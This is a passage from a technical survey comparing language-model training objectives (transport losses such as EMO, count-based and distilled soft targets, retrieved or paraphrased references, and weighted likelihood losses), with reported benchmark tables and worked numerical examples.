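trace a curve, and Mauve is the area under it, with the constant $c$ usually set to 5. The first coordinate falls when the model writes text that people wouldn't, and the second when it fails to write text that people would. Identical distributions score 1. Across eight combinations of GPT-2 models and sampling methods, the ranking by Mauve had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking of how human the texts seemed.

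For the main test, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, on six collections of text. Each model then continued unseen texts from their opening tokens, sampling each new token from its unmodified probabilities. The table gives Mauve scores multiplied by 100.

| Text | GPT-2: likelihood | GPT-2: EMO | OPT-125M: likelihood | OPT-125M: EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
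| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 77.5 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 77.1 | 82.1 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| WebText (web pages) | 75.5 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 80.7 |
| Penn Treebank (financial news) | 76.1 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 83.6 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
| AG News (news) | 75.0 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 84.8 |

EMO won all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.2 points for GPT-2 and 4.3 for OPT-125M.

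### Larger models

Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on WikiText-103 and tested them on eight tasks, such as naming the emotion in a tweet, sorting news by subject and answering exam questions. Each prompt included a few solved examples. The next table shows the models' average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | Likelihood (%) | EMO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
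| LLaMA-7B | 75.0 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 78.0 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 77.2 | 77.0 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80.1 | 80.1 | 83.8 |

Fine-tuning by likelihood barely changed accuracy, while fine-tuning with EMO raised it by 3.5 to 4.0 points. The gains were uneven. On LLaMA-7B, accuracy on tweets was 53.5 with likelihood and 65.6 with EMO, but accuracy on customer reviews was 92.0 with both.

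GPT-4 compared each instruction-tuned model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. It preferred LLaMA-7B's answers in 59.3 percent of comparisons after likelihood training and in 68.4 percent after EMO training. For LLaMA2-13B, the figures were 67.3 and 79.1 percent. EMO's answers were slightly shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the difference. EMO's advantage on LLaMA2-7B shrank from 11.0 points with the original set of instructions to 2.6 with a more refined set.

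### Where the loss leads over many examples

The transport loss has a weakness when a context has several good continuations. The loss is linear in the model's probabilities, so its average over many examples is also linear, and this average equals the upper bound with the true distribution as the target. A linear loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the single token with the smallest average distance from the correct ones.

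Suppose again that writers choose "glad" 60 percent of the time and "happy" 40 percent. The table compares the true earth mover's distance with the loss that training on individual examples would minimise.

| Model's probabilities for "glad" and "happy" | Earth mover's distance | Average transport loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (correct) | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

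The true distance is lowest for the correct model, but the average loss is lowest for the model that always writes "glad". The transport loss is therefore not a strictly proper scoring rule. The lowest average loss can even come from always writing a word that no writer chose. Suppose half the texts have "two" and half have "four", and the penalty is 0.7 for writing one of these in place of the other and 0.3 for writing "three" in place of either. The average loss is then 0.35 for always writing "two" or always writing "four", and 0.30 for always writing "three".

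Ren and colleagues concede that the optimum of their loss is one-hot even when the target gives probability to several tokens. Their alternative weights the difference $|p_i - q_i|$ by the average cost of token $i$. But it needs the whole target distribution, which ordinary text doesn't supply. For a one-hot target, it reduces to the original loss.

This is a second reason to keep likelihood in the mixture, besides the small gradients. Log loss becomes infinite if a word that writers use gets zero probability, so minimising the combined loss always leaves "happy" some probability, though it still favours the leading word. If $w$ is computed from the average of the two losses over all occurrences of the context, the probabilities settle at about 0.67 for "glad" and 0.33 for "happy", and more data wouldn't bring them back to 0.6 and 0.4.

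### Whether a sharper distribution would do as well

In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues knew the true distribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 250,000 paragraphs generated by GPT-2 Large, whose probabilities they could compute.

| Training | Model's perplexity on the generator's text | Generator's perplexity on the model's text | Mauve (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 70.1 | 114.46 | 77.5 |
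| EMO | 74.9 | 55.85 | 83.4 |

EMO halved the generator's perplexity on the model's text, so the model wrote far fewer passages that the generator would be unlikely to write. But the model's own perplexity on the generator's text rose, which means that EMO moved the model further from the generator's distribution, as measured by the KL divergence that maximum likelihood training minimises. Ren and colleagues attribute the rise to EMO taking other plausible tokens into account. A simpler explanation is that EMO takes probability away from the generator's less common choices.

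A perfect copy of the generator would have roughly the same perplexity in both columns, and that value couldn't be much above 70, so the likelihood model's 114.46 is clearly too high. Whether 55.85 is about right or too low depends on the generator's perplexity on its own text, which is missing from the comparison.

Sharpening a likelihood model produces a similar pattern without any information about meaning. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* that likelihood training rewards coverage, so a model leaves some probability on every token in every context, and sampling sometimes picks a bad one. Common adjustments at the time of writing, such as lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, give up some coverage for better average quality. They think this suits a text generator because a single bad output may leave a lasting impression,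 while users rarely notice the absence of one good sentence.

Pillutla and colleagues measured the effect of nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. For the largest GPT-2 model, it raised Mauve from 0.88 to 0.94 and human judges preferred the resulting text, but a version of perplexity adapted to zero probabilities worsened from 11.4 to 13.7. The gain in Mauve is about as large as EMO's average gain for GPT-2, though the models and settings differ. Sharpening the distribution too much is harmful, since always choosing the most likely token gave a Mauve score of only 0.02.

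*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) tuned several rules for excluding tokens to get the highest Mauve score from each size of GPT-2, and found that the rules performed similarly. Ren and colleagues sampled without any such rule, so their likelihood models lacked an easy improvement that most text generators use. A fairer test would compare EMO with a likelihood model at its best temperature or cutoff.

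Another useful control would give every wrong token the same penalty of 1. The transport loss then becomes $1 - p_{\text{ref}}$, whose gradient is the likelihood gradient multiplied by $p_{\text{ref}}$. This sharpens predictions without taking word meaning into account. TaiLr and MixCE, two other objectives that Ren and colleagues tested, also scale the likelihood gradient by a factor that grows with $p_{\text{ref}}$, and they improved Mauve much less than EMO did. This suggests that distance-based penalties help, although EMO also weights its extra term differently.

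The classification results are harder to attribute to sharpness alone. Lowering the temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely in the same context, so it should hardly affect a choice between one-word labels. EMO must therefore have changed how the model ranked some answers. Still, MixCE, which uses no information about meaning, achieved more than half of EMO's gain over likelihood on the first two LLaMA models.

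### An independent comparison

In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used EMO as one of the baselines for their own method. They used the same optimiser settings as Ren and colleagues and again sampled from unmodified probabilities. The models were not trained on the kinds of text in WebText and WritingPrompts, which partly explains their low scores on those datasets.

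| Model and training | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | WebText | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, likelihood | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| OPT-125M, EMO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, likelihood | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, EMO | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, likelihood | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, EMO | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

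The improvement for GPT-2 held up, but the improvement for OPT-125M on Wikipedia text did not. For GPT-Neo, the differences were no larger than the highest standard error in the comparison, 0.048. EMO therefore seems to help some models, but less generally than the original results suggested.

Cen and colleagues propose a method that uses similar words without grading wrong words by their distance from the right one. It keeps the logarithmic loss and the one-hot target, and inserts synonyms at random places in the preceding text, both in training and in use. On WikiText-2 it scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87 for the three models, higher than EMO each time.

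### Later transport losses

*WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses transport for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher usually gives several tokens substantial probability, so the weakness of a linear loss affects distillation from the start.

Their method adds a reward for entropy to the transport problem, which spreads out the plan and lets a program find it by repeatedly rescaling rows and columns. The stronger this reward, the closer the plan comes to $p_i q_j$, the one behind EMO's bound. It also introduces the same kind of bias, since the student with the lowest cost is generally not the one that matches the teacher. Na and colleagues correct this with the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts the cost of moving each distribution onto itself:

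$$S(p, q) = W(p, q) - \tfrac{1}{2} W(p, p) - \tfrac{1}{2} W(q, q)$$

where $W$ is the cost with the entropy reward. Applying this correction to EMO's bound shows how it works. In the example with "glad" and "happy", the correct model now scores 0, the model with the probabilities swapped scores 0.004, and the model that always writes "glad" scores 0.016.

Na and colleagues also ran the kind of control that EMO lacked. They distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.1 billion, using different penalties for wrong words. The scores are averages over five sets of instructions of ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words an output shares with a reference. AMiD is the strongest earlier method in this setup.

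| Method | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| AMiD | 23.36 |
| Transport, equal costs | 22.08 |
| Transport, costs shuffled among tokens | 23.47 |
| Transport, costs from word vectors | 23.94 |

Shuffling the costs removed most of the gain over AMiD, which is direct but modest evidence that the relations between words matter. The last two rows differ by only 0.47, with reported uncertainties of 0.26 and 0.15 over three training runs. Shuffled costs did much better than equal ones, so part of the benefit of uneven costs doesn't come from meaning. The method took about twice as long to train as its competitors, though it stayed ahead when they were given equal training time.

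*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) avoids the linear loss in another way. It averages a set of numerical features over the model's completions and over the real ones, then squares the difference between the two averages. If the features are detailed enough, only the true distribution brings this loss to zero. Like EMO, the method keeps ordinary likelihood in the objective. *Losses that Cook* (2026) does too. It fine-tuned a model to write recipes, giving likelihood a weight of 0.6 to keep the text fluent and a transport loss a weight of 0.4.

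Other work uses transport for different purposes. In *Improving Text Generation with Student-Forcing Optimal Transport*, Li, Li and colleagues used it to counter exposure bias by matching the sequences a model generates from reference text with those it generates from its own output. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting point. With word vectors from either of two models, it did better than the usual KL penalty. *SOL* (2026) uses transport to evaluate text generators, a task similar to Mauve's.

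All the training losses depend on sensible distances. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) applies the earth mover's distance to numbers, where arithmetic defines how far apart two values are. Penalizing each digit separately can still mislead, since 199 and 200 differ in every digit but are only 1 apart. Words have no such scale, and Akman and colleagues consider it useful that log loss ignores distances when neighbouring tokens have unrelated meanings. Word vectors also place "Tuesday" near "Wednesday", so a transport loss gives the wrong day a small penalty, just as smoothing by similarity gives it a share of the target.

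## The view that the target distribution should come from data

Word vectors don't depend on context, so they can't show which substitutes fit a particular sentence. Another approach builds the target distribution from evidence of what people write in a given context. A trainer can count what follows that context in a large body of text, use another model's predictions, look for real sentences that resemble the reference, or collect more references for the same input. This evidence becomes scarcer as it matches the input more closely.

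### Counting what comes next

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words, and an n-gram table records how often each word follows each sequence of $n-1$ words. Suppose "am so" occurs ten times in the training text, six times before "glad", three times before "happy" and once before "sorry". Dividing these counts by ten gives a soft target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Galaxy" gets a probability of 0 because it never follows "am so" in the text.

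If the model also sees only "am so", this target doesn't change what it should learn, because the ten one-hot targets average to the same distribution. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio tested this case in *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017). They limited a network's context to $n-1$ words, trained it on a million words of news, and compared one-hot targets with targets based on counts. The table gives the perplexities.

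| Sequence length | Within sentences: one-hot | Within sentences: counts | Across sentences: one-hot | Across sentences: counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 106 | 103 | 104 | 102 |
| 9 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 91 |
| 13 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 87 |

Chelba and colleagues call the benefit slight and say that it shrinks as the context grows, though the right half of the table doesn't show that. Longer contexts do have fewer matches in the training text to count. In the same data, 81 percent of the word pairs in the test text had occurred in training, but only 8.6 percent of the five-word sequences and 2 percent of the nine-word sequences.

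Short contexts repeat more often, but they can give probability to words that the full context rules out. After "She has lost her job and I am so", only "sorry" fits, yet the table for "am so" gives "glad" and "happy" a combined probability of 0.9. Averaging the table with the one-hot target would still give "glad" a probability of 0.3. Counts don't solve the wrong-weekday problem either, since every day of the week follows "We close on" somewhere.

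Sathe and Sarawagi (2024) avoid this mismatch in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* by using counts only where the model also has a short context. Training cuts the text into snippets, so the model has only a few preceding tokens near the start of each one. They use count targets for the first eight positions and ordinary likelihood for the rest.

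To save storage, their method, CoCoNTs, keeps only the most frequent next tokens and adjusts the target so that it is still right on average. Suppose it keeps "glad" and "happy", which have a combined probability $P$ of 0.9. It multiplies their counts-based probabilities by $v$ when the actual next word is one of the two. Otherwise it multiplies them by $u$ and adds a full 1 for the actual word:

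$$u = \frac{1}{1.5 - P}, \qquad v = \frac{1 - (1 - P)\,u}{P}$$

Here $u$ is 1.67 and $v$ is 0.93. Nine times out of ten, the target is 0.56 for "glad" and 0.28 for "happy". One time out of ten, it is 1 for "glad", 0.5 for "happy" and 1 for "sorry". Neither target adds up to 1, but their weighted average is 0.6 for "glad", 0.3 for "happy" and 0.1 for "sorry".

Sathe and Sarawagi fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia text. For one of the models, they included D2GPo, which ranks words by the similarity of their vectors. The table gives the perplexities.

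| Model | Likelihood | D2GPo | Full counts | CoCoNTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.3 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 22.7 | not tested | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| OPT-125M | 19.4 | not tested | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 16.6 | not tested | not tested | 15.7 |

On GPT-2, counts clearly worked better than word vectors. On OPT-125M, however, the full counts brought no gain while the approximation to them did, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Count targets and likelihood have the same optimum at the first eight positions, which suggests that the gains come from steadier training rather than a better objective. Models trained on counts reached the perplexity of likelihood training in about half as many steps, but in a longer run, 20,000 extra steps narrowed their lead only from 2.5 to 2.3.

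Using the counts takes extra time and memory. In one pretraining test, full counts lengthened training by 35 percent and CoCoNTs by 19 percent. For 2.6 billion tokens of medical text, a simple version of the table didn't fit in 256 gigabytes of memory. The results also depend on which text is counted. Adding medical text to the Wikipedia table lowered CoCoNTs' perplexity on medical text from 39.0 to 36.2 but raised it on Wikipedia from 20.7 to 20.9.

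*NDP* (Ruan, Abudula and colleagues, 2024) proposes Next Distribution Prediction for instruction tuning. The method averages the targets from two tables. The first table is keyed by the question and the answer so far, and since few questions repeat, its target is usually one-hot. The second is keyed by only the answer so far. This gives many more matches but ignores the question, so the target after "The capital of this country is" includes both "Paris" and "Rome", whichever country the question is about.

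NDP also distorts the counts by putting them through a softmax instead of dividing them by their total. The softmax temperature is set to leave a preset share of the probability for words with a count of zero. With a vocabulary of 10,000 and a share of 0.1, counts of 6, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.897 for "glad", 0.003 for "happy" and 0.0001 for "sorry". "Happy" gets about a three-hundredth of the probability of "glad", though it was half as common. Where one word leads the counts, the result is close to a one-hot target on that word, even when the next word in the training text is a different one.

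The next table shows average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming after fine-tuning on 220,000 instructions.

| Model | Likelihood | Label smoothing | NDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 42.65 | 41.33 | 43.26 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.12 | 52.13 | 54.59 |

NDP's lead over maximum likelihood training is small, and on Gemma nearly two-thirds of it comes from seven more correct answers on a programming test with 164 problems. The gains in translation were larger, with NDP raising average English–German BLEU by 0.3, 0.9 and 2.0 points for three sizes of T5.

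Ruan and colleagues report their biggest gain, 10.75 points over likelihood, for LLaMA3-8B on four medical tests, but that version of NDP had extra medical papers in its second table. Without them the gain was 1.84 points. It came entirely from one test, where the score rose from 13.4 to 53.7, while the other three scores fell. The experiment is better evidence for adding relevant text than for replacing one-hot targets.

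### Borrowing another model's predictions

A neural language model can predict what follows a context that never occurred in its training text, so it can supply a target where a table has nothing to count. This is especially attractive in translation between languages with few translated texts, since there is usually far more untranslated text to train a language model on. Baziotis, Haddow and Birch (2020), in *Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, added such a model's predictions $m$ to the loss of a translation model $p$:

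$$L = -\log p_{\text{ref}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m)$$

The language model's input includes the translation so far but not the source sentence, so it often gives a wrong word a higher probability than the right one. The direction of the KL divergence limits the penalty when the translation model differs from it. Suppose the source calls for "glad", to which the language model gives a probability of only 0.1. If the translation model gives "glad" a probability of 1, the penalty is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3, before weighting by $\lambda$. In the other direction the penalty would be infinite, because the translation model gives zero probability to other words that the language model gives some probability.

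Baziotis and colleagues trained translation models on about 276,000 English–German and 192,000 English–Turkish sentence pairs, and used language models trained on three million sentences each. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and softened both distributions in the KL term with a temperature of 2. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Translation | Likelihood | Label smoothing | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|
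| German to English | 26.9 | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| English to German | 25.6 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Turkish to English | 16.6 | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| English to Turkish | 11.2 | 12.6 | 13.8 |

Label smoothing alone achieves about half of the gain. The rest seems to come from the content of the predictions, since the translation model trained with the prior was more confident than the smoothed one and still translated better.

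In further tests on subsets of the German–English data, the prior beat label smoothing at every size, down to 10,000 sentence pairs. Baziotis and colleagues expected the benefit to fade when data is plentiful. A better language model didn't always help. Training it on ten times as much text improved translation into German but not into English, and GPT-2 brought no measurable gain. When they gave the KL term the same weight as likelihood and left out the softening, quality began to fall, which they attribute to the model relying too little on the source.

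Knowledge distillation avoids this blindness by using a teacher that has the same input as the student. The usual loss mixes likelihood with the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution $t$ to the student's:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{likelihood}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(t \,\|\, p)$$

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, using 24 teachers that differed in size and amount of training. The table below gives some of the improvements over ordinary pretraining, in percent. "Familiar" text comes from the same collection as the training data.

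| Teacher: parameters, training tokens | Perplexity, familiar text | Perplexity, other text | Accuracy on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, 10 billion | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

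Even a teacher of the same size as the student, with the same amount of training, improved the student's results on all three measures. But the teacher's training text was a separate sample from the same collection, so its predictions may have contained information from passages the student was not trained on. The largest and best-trained teacher was not the most useful. Training on the teacher's predictions alone was generally worse than mixing them with likelihood, and weak teachers worked best with a low $\alpha$.

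These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of distillation, because Lu and Liu tried six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and report the best one for each kind of measure. The percentages are also relative, so a 1.5 percent improvement on the ordinary student's average accuracy of 40.1 percent is only about 0.6 of a percentage point.

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) offers an explanation of distillation that doesn't depend on grading errors. Even when a student already predicts the true probabilities, the gradients from one-hot targets cancel only on average, so each example still changes the model. If the same student is trained on a perfect teacher's probabilities instead, the gradient is zero on every example.

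Xie and colleagues proved that, for generalised linear models such as logistic regression, both kinds of target lead to the same solution, but training on the teacher's predictions reaches it with less noise. This advantage grows with the uncertainty of the labels. They found the same pattern in a test with small GPT-2 models, where distillation reached a given loss in fewer steps on every part of the data and saved the most steps on text whose next token was hardest to predict.

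A real teacher also makes mistakes, and more training text would not remove them. Consistent with this, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that ordinary training always overtakes distillation once the student has enough data or computing power. Similarly, in the earlier calculation with "glad" and "happy", softened targets helped only while observations were few.

Training on a teacher's predictions can do harm when small errors ruin the output. *SMolLM* (2026) studies small models that write molecular formulas. With one-hot targets, 98.1 percent of their formulas were valid. An equal mixture with the teacher's predictions lowered this to 91.9 percent, and the teacher's predictions alone lowered it to 89.3 percent. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the drop is large. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to favour distillation, but its teacher had been trained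 with label smoothing, and the benefit disappeared with an unsmoothed teacher.

### Finding real sentences close to the reference

Counts and teachers usually supply alternatives one token at a time. In *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems*, Lukasik, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead searched the training set for whole sentences that resemble the reference. People wrote these sentences, so they should be good, unlike those that Elbayad and colleagues made by swapping words.

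The search uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn every target sentence into a vector, and takes the 100 sentences closest to the reference $y$. It then keeps the five with the highest BLEU scores against $y$. If $R$ is the set of these five and $x$ is the source sentence, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{|R|} \sum_{y' \in R} \log p(y' \mid x)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the reference gets 91 percent of the total weight and each neighbour just under 2 percent.

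For "Yesterday, he scored a 94 on his final", the search found "He had 94 points in the final test yesterday", which is an excellent paraphrase. The next result was "But the child just scored 9 points on the Apgar test", which is about a medical check on newborns. Both count equally as alternative translations of the source. The training set contains good paraphrases of some sentences, but probably not of most.

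The table compares this method with other ways of choosing alternatives, in BLEU.

| Alternatives | English to German | English to Czech | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.03 | 21.19 | 39.66 |
| All tokens equally (label smoothing) | 28.72 | 21.47 | 39.87 |
| Random sentences from the batch | 28.81 | 21.26 | 39.21 |
| Artificial sentences with swapped words | 29.19 | 20.94 | 40.19 |
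| Retrieved sentences, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 29.99 | 22.82 | 39.84 |
| Retrieved sentences, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 29.51 | 22.30 | 40.82 |

Random sentences are just as fluent as retrieved ones, so their poor results show that fluency isn't enough. Similarity in BERT's vectors wasn't enough either. Lukasik and colleagues found no improvement over the baseline without the selection by BLEU, presumably because sentences on the same subject often make quite different claims. Too strict a selection also hurt the results, as did changing the number of neighbours from five. In Czech, the score was 22.82 with five neighbours, 22.23 with three and 21.86 with ten.

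The advantage over the strongest alternative in each language is 0.6 to 1.4 BLEU, which is more than most of the gains from word vectors. But the best $\alpha$ for German and Czech was ten times the best for French, and at that higher value French did no better than with label smoothing. Retrieval also requires an encoder and a search through the whole training set, and training time grows with the number of neighbours.

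### Collecting more references

The most direct evidence about the target distribution is another person's answer to the same input. Training on several human references needs no new loss, because ordinary likelihood averages them into a soft target. In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, five independent references would cut the expected error from 0.18 with one reference to 0.036, without the permanent bias of an artificially softened target.

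However, human references are expensive, and most translation data has only one per sentence. Literature is a partial exception, since many novels exist in several translations. *Learning from Many Voices* (2024) uses both human and synthetic references for literary translation.

Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, replaced the human translators with a paraphraser, a network that rewrites English sentences. Each time a training pair comes up, the paraphraser draws a new version $y'$ of the reference $y$, one token at a time. At every position, the translation model learns the paraphraser's whole distribution $r$ over the next token:

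$$L = -\sum_i \sum_v r(v \mid y, y'_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x, y'_{<i})$$

Here $y'_{<i}$ is the part of the paraphrase before position $i$. Unlike smoothing by word vectors, this method takes the preceding words into account, so a good paraphraser gives "pear" very little probability after drawing "an". Half the time, training used the original reference with ordinary likelihood and label smoothing.

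On 12 small data sets, with 8,000 to 47,000 sentence pairs each, the method raised BLEU by 1.2 to 7.0 points over a baseline that already used label smoothing. Khayrallah and colleagues also tested its parts separately. Averaged over the 12 data sets, the scores were:

| Training | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original references only | 17.1 |
| One fixed paraphrase added | 18.0 |
| Fixed paraphrase, soft targets | 19.0 |
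| New paraphrase each time, one-hot targets | 19.5 |
| New paraphrase each time, soft targets | 20.0 |

Most of the gain came from varied sentences, even with one-hot targets, and soft targets added only about half a point. A single fixed paraphrase lowered BLEU by 2.1 and 2.6 points on the two data sets with the highest scores.

The benefit also shrinks as the amount of training data grows. For Bengali, it was 3.7 points with 25,000 sentence pairs, 0.8 with 100,000 and an insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. Training takes about three times as long as with maximum likelihood, and the method needs a good paraphraser for the target language. The paraphraser here was trained on data derived from more than 50 million lines of Czech and English, so part of the improvement comes from that much larger collection.

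*SwitchOut* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2018) takes far less computation because it replaces words with others drawn at random from the vocabulary. It derives this method from the assumptions that real sentences are more varied than the training set and that similar sentence pairs are about equally likely. These assumptions lead to a softmax over similarities, as in RAML, but SwitchOut applies it to the source sentence as well as the target.

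Its sampling is also easier to control. For a sentence of $N$ words, the program draws a number $n$ from 0 to $N$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n/\tau}$, then replaces each word with probability $n/N$. Unlike RAML's exact formula, this one does not depend on the number of possible replacements, so at a temperature $\tau$ of 1, a ten-word sentence stays unchanged about 72 percent of the time whatever the size of the vocabulary.

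| Random words in | English to German | German to English | English to Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 21.73 | 29.81 | 27.97 |
| Source (SwitchOut) | 22.78 | 29.94 | 28.67 |
| Target (RAML) | 22.83 | 30.66 | 28.88 |
| Both | 23.13 | 30.98 | 29.09 |

Damaging the source sentences raised BLEU by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although it adds no acceptable translations. It helped most on test sentences unlike any in the training set. Gains of this size are therefore weak evidence that a method has found good alternative translations, though paraphrases produced much larger gains on the smallest data sets.

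Extra references are now much easier to get because a strong language model can serve as the teacher. Sampling the teacher's answers and training on them by likelihood has the same goal as matching its probabilities, though *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that the two methods can produce different student models when the data and the student's capacity are limited. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) distinguishes two ways to enlarge such data, which are adding questions to cover more topics and adding answers per question to show different ways to reason about the same problem.

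*OpenThoughts* (2025) compared training reasoning models on 1, 4 and 16 answers per question. In programming, one answer per question scored 0.7 points lower than four, though the four-answer set also left out duplicate questions. In mathematics, again without duplicates, four answers scored highest and 16 came second. The final recipe used 16 in every subject.

The benefit of sampling more answers should shrink quickly when a question has only a few good solutions. If a teacher uses two solutions equally often, a single answer always misses one of them. Four answers miss one 12.5 percent of the time, and 16 almost never do. However, more samples don't remove the teacher's errors. An error it makes in a tenth of its answers will appear in about a tenth of the references unless someone filters them.

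## The view that training should sharpen predictions instead of softening them

Soft targets and graded losses address the concern that likelihood training puts too large a penalty on good alternatives to the reference. Other researchers think this training relies too much on the reference. If a well-trained model gives the reference a probability of 0.01, the reference may be a rare but correct choice, or it may be a misprint, a clumsy phrase or a wrong step in a worked solution. Likelihood training pushes the model hardest towards these low-probability references. The proposed remedy is to have the model learn less from them, which usually makes its predictions sharper.

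### Putting a weight on the likelihood gradient

Let $p$ be the probability a model gives the reference token, and let the loss be any decreasing function $f(p)$. By the chain rule, its gradient on each logit is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = w(p) \times \begin{cases} p - 1 & \text{for the reference token} \\ p_i & \text{for every other token} \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = -p\,f'(p)$$

The part in braces is the likelihood gradient, so any loss that depends only on $p$ amounts to likelihood with a weight. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of such losses:

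$$f_a(p) = \frac{1 - p^a}{a}$$

Here $f_a'(p) = -p^{a-1}$, so the weight is $p^a$. As $a$ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 and the loss approaches $-\log p$. When $a = 1$, the weight is $p$ and the loss is $1 - p$. Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin (2026), in *Alpha Diffusion Language Models*, call the family generalized cross-entropy and point out that its loss never exceeds $1/a$, whereas log loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. This bound limits the damage a single bad reference can do.

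Several earlier methods have weights of a similar kind. GOLD uses the square root of $p$, which is the case $a = 0.5$. TaiLr starts from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a one-hot target this distance is $1 - p$, so its weight is $p$. TaiLr moves part of the way back to likelihood with the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p}{\gamma + (1 - \gamma)\,p}$$

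which equals $p$ when $\gamma$ is 1 and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 0.

MixCE adds a reverse cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which penalises a model for writing text that people wouldn't write. The true probabilities $q_i$ are unknown, so MixCE replaces $\log q_i$ with $q_i$. The resulting sum, $\sum_i p_i q_i$, is the average probability that the model gives to real text, and it can be estimated from the references. Maximising this sum gives the weight $p$ again, and mixing in a share $\eta$ of likelihood changes the weight to $\eta + (1 - \eta)\,p$.

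Focal loss, $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, works in the opposite direction. Its inventors wanted an image detector to concentrate on difficult examples, so the loss gives almost no weight to references the model already predicts well. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the reference's logit.

| Loss | Push when $p$ = 0.01 | Push when $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ($a = 0$) | 0.990 | 0.100 |
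| GOLD ($a = 0.5$) | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| $1 - p$ ($a = 1$) | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| TaiLr, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| MixCE, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 1.061 | 0.003 |

Likelihood training pushes the improbable reference up about ten times as hard as the probable one, whereas with $a = 1$ the push is about nine times as strong for the probable reference.

None of these losses ranks the wrong tokens, because the same weight multiplies the gradient on every logit. Models A and B both give "glad" a probability of 0.4, so with $a = 1$ they both have a loss of 0.6. For model A, the downward push on "happy" falls from 0.50 to 0.20 and the push on "galaxy" from 0.05 to 0.02, so "happy" still gets ten times as much. The weight controls how strongly the reference influences training, but it doesn't depend on which mistakes are sensible.

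### A sharper copy of the data

Over many examples, these losses no longer lead to the data's own distribution. If token $i$ follows a context with true probability $q_i$, the expected loss is lowest when $q_i\,p_i^{a-1}$ has the same value for every token, which gives

$$p_i \propto q_i^{1/(1-a)}$$

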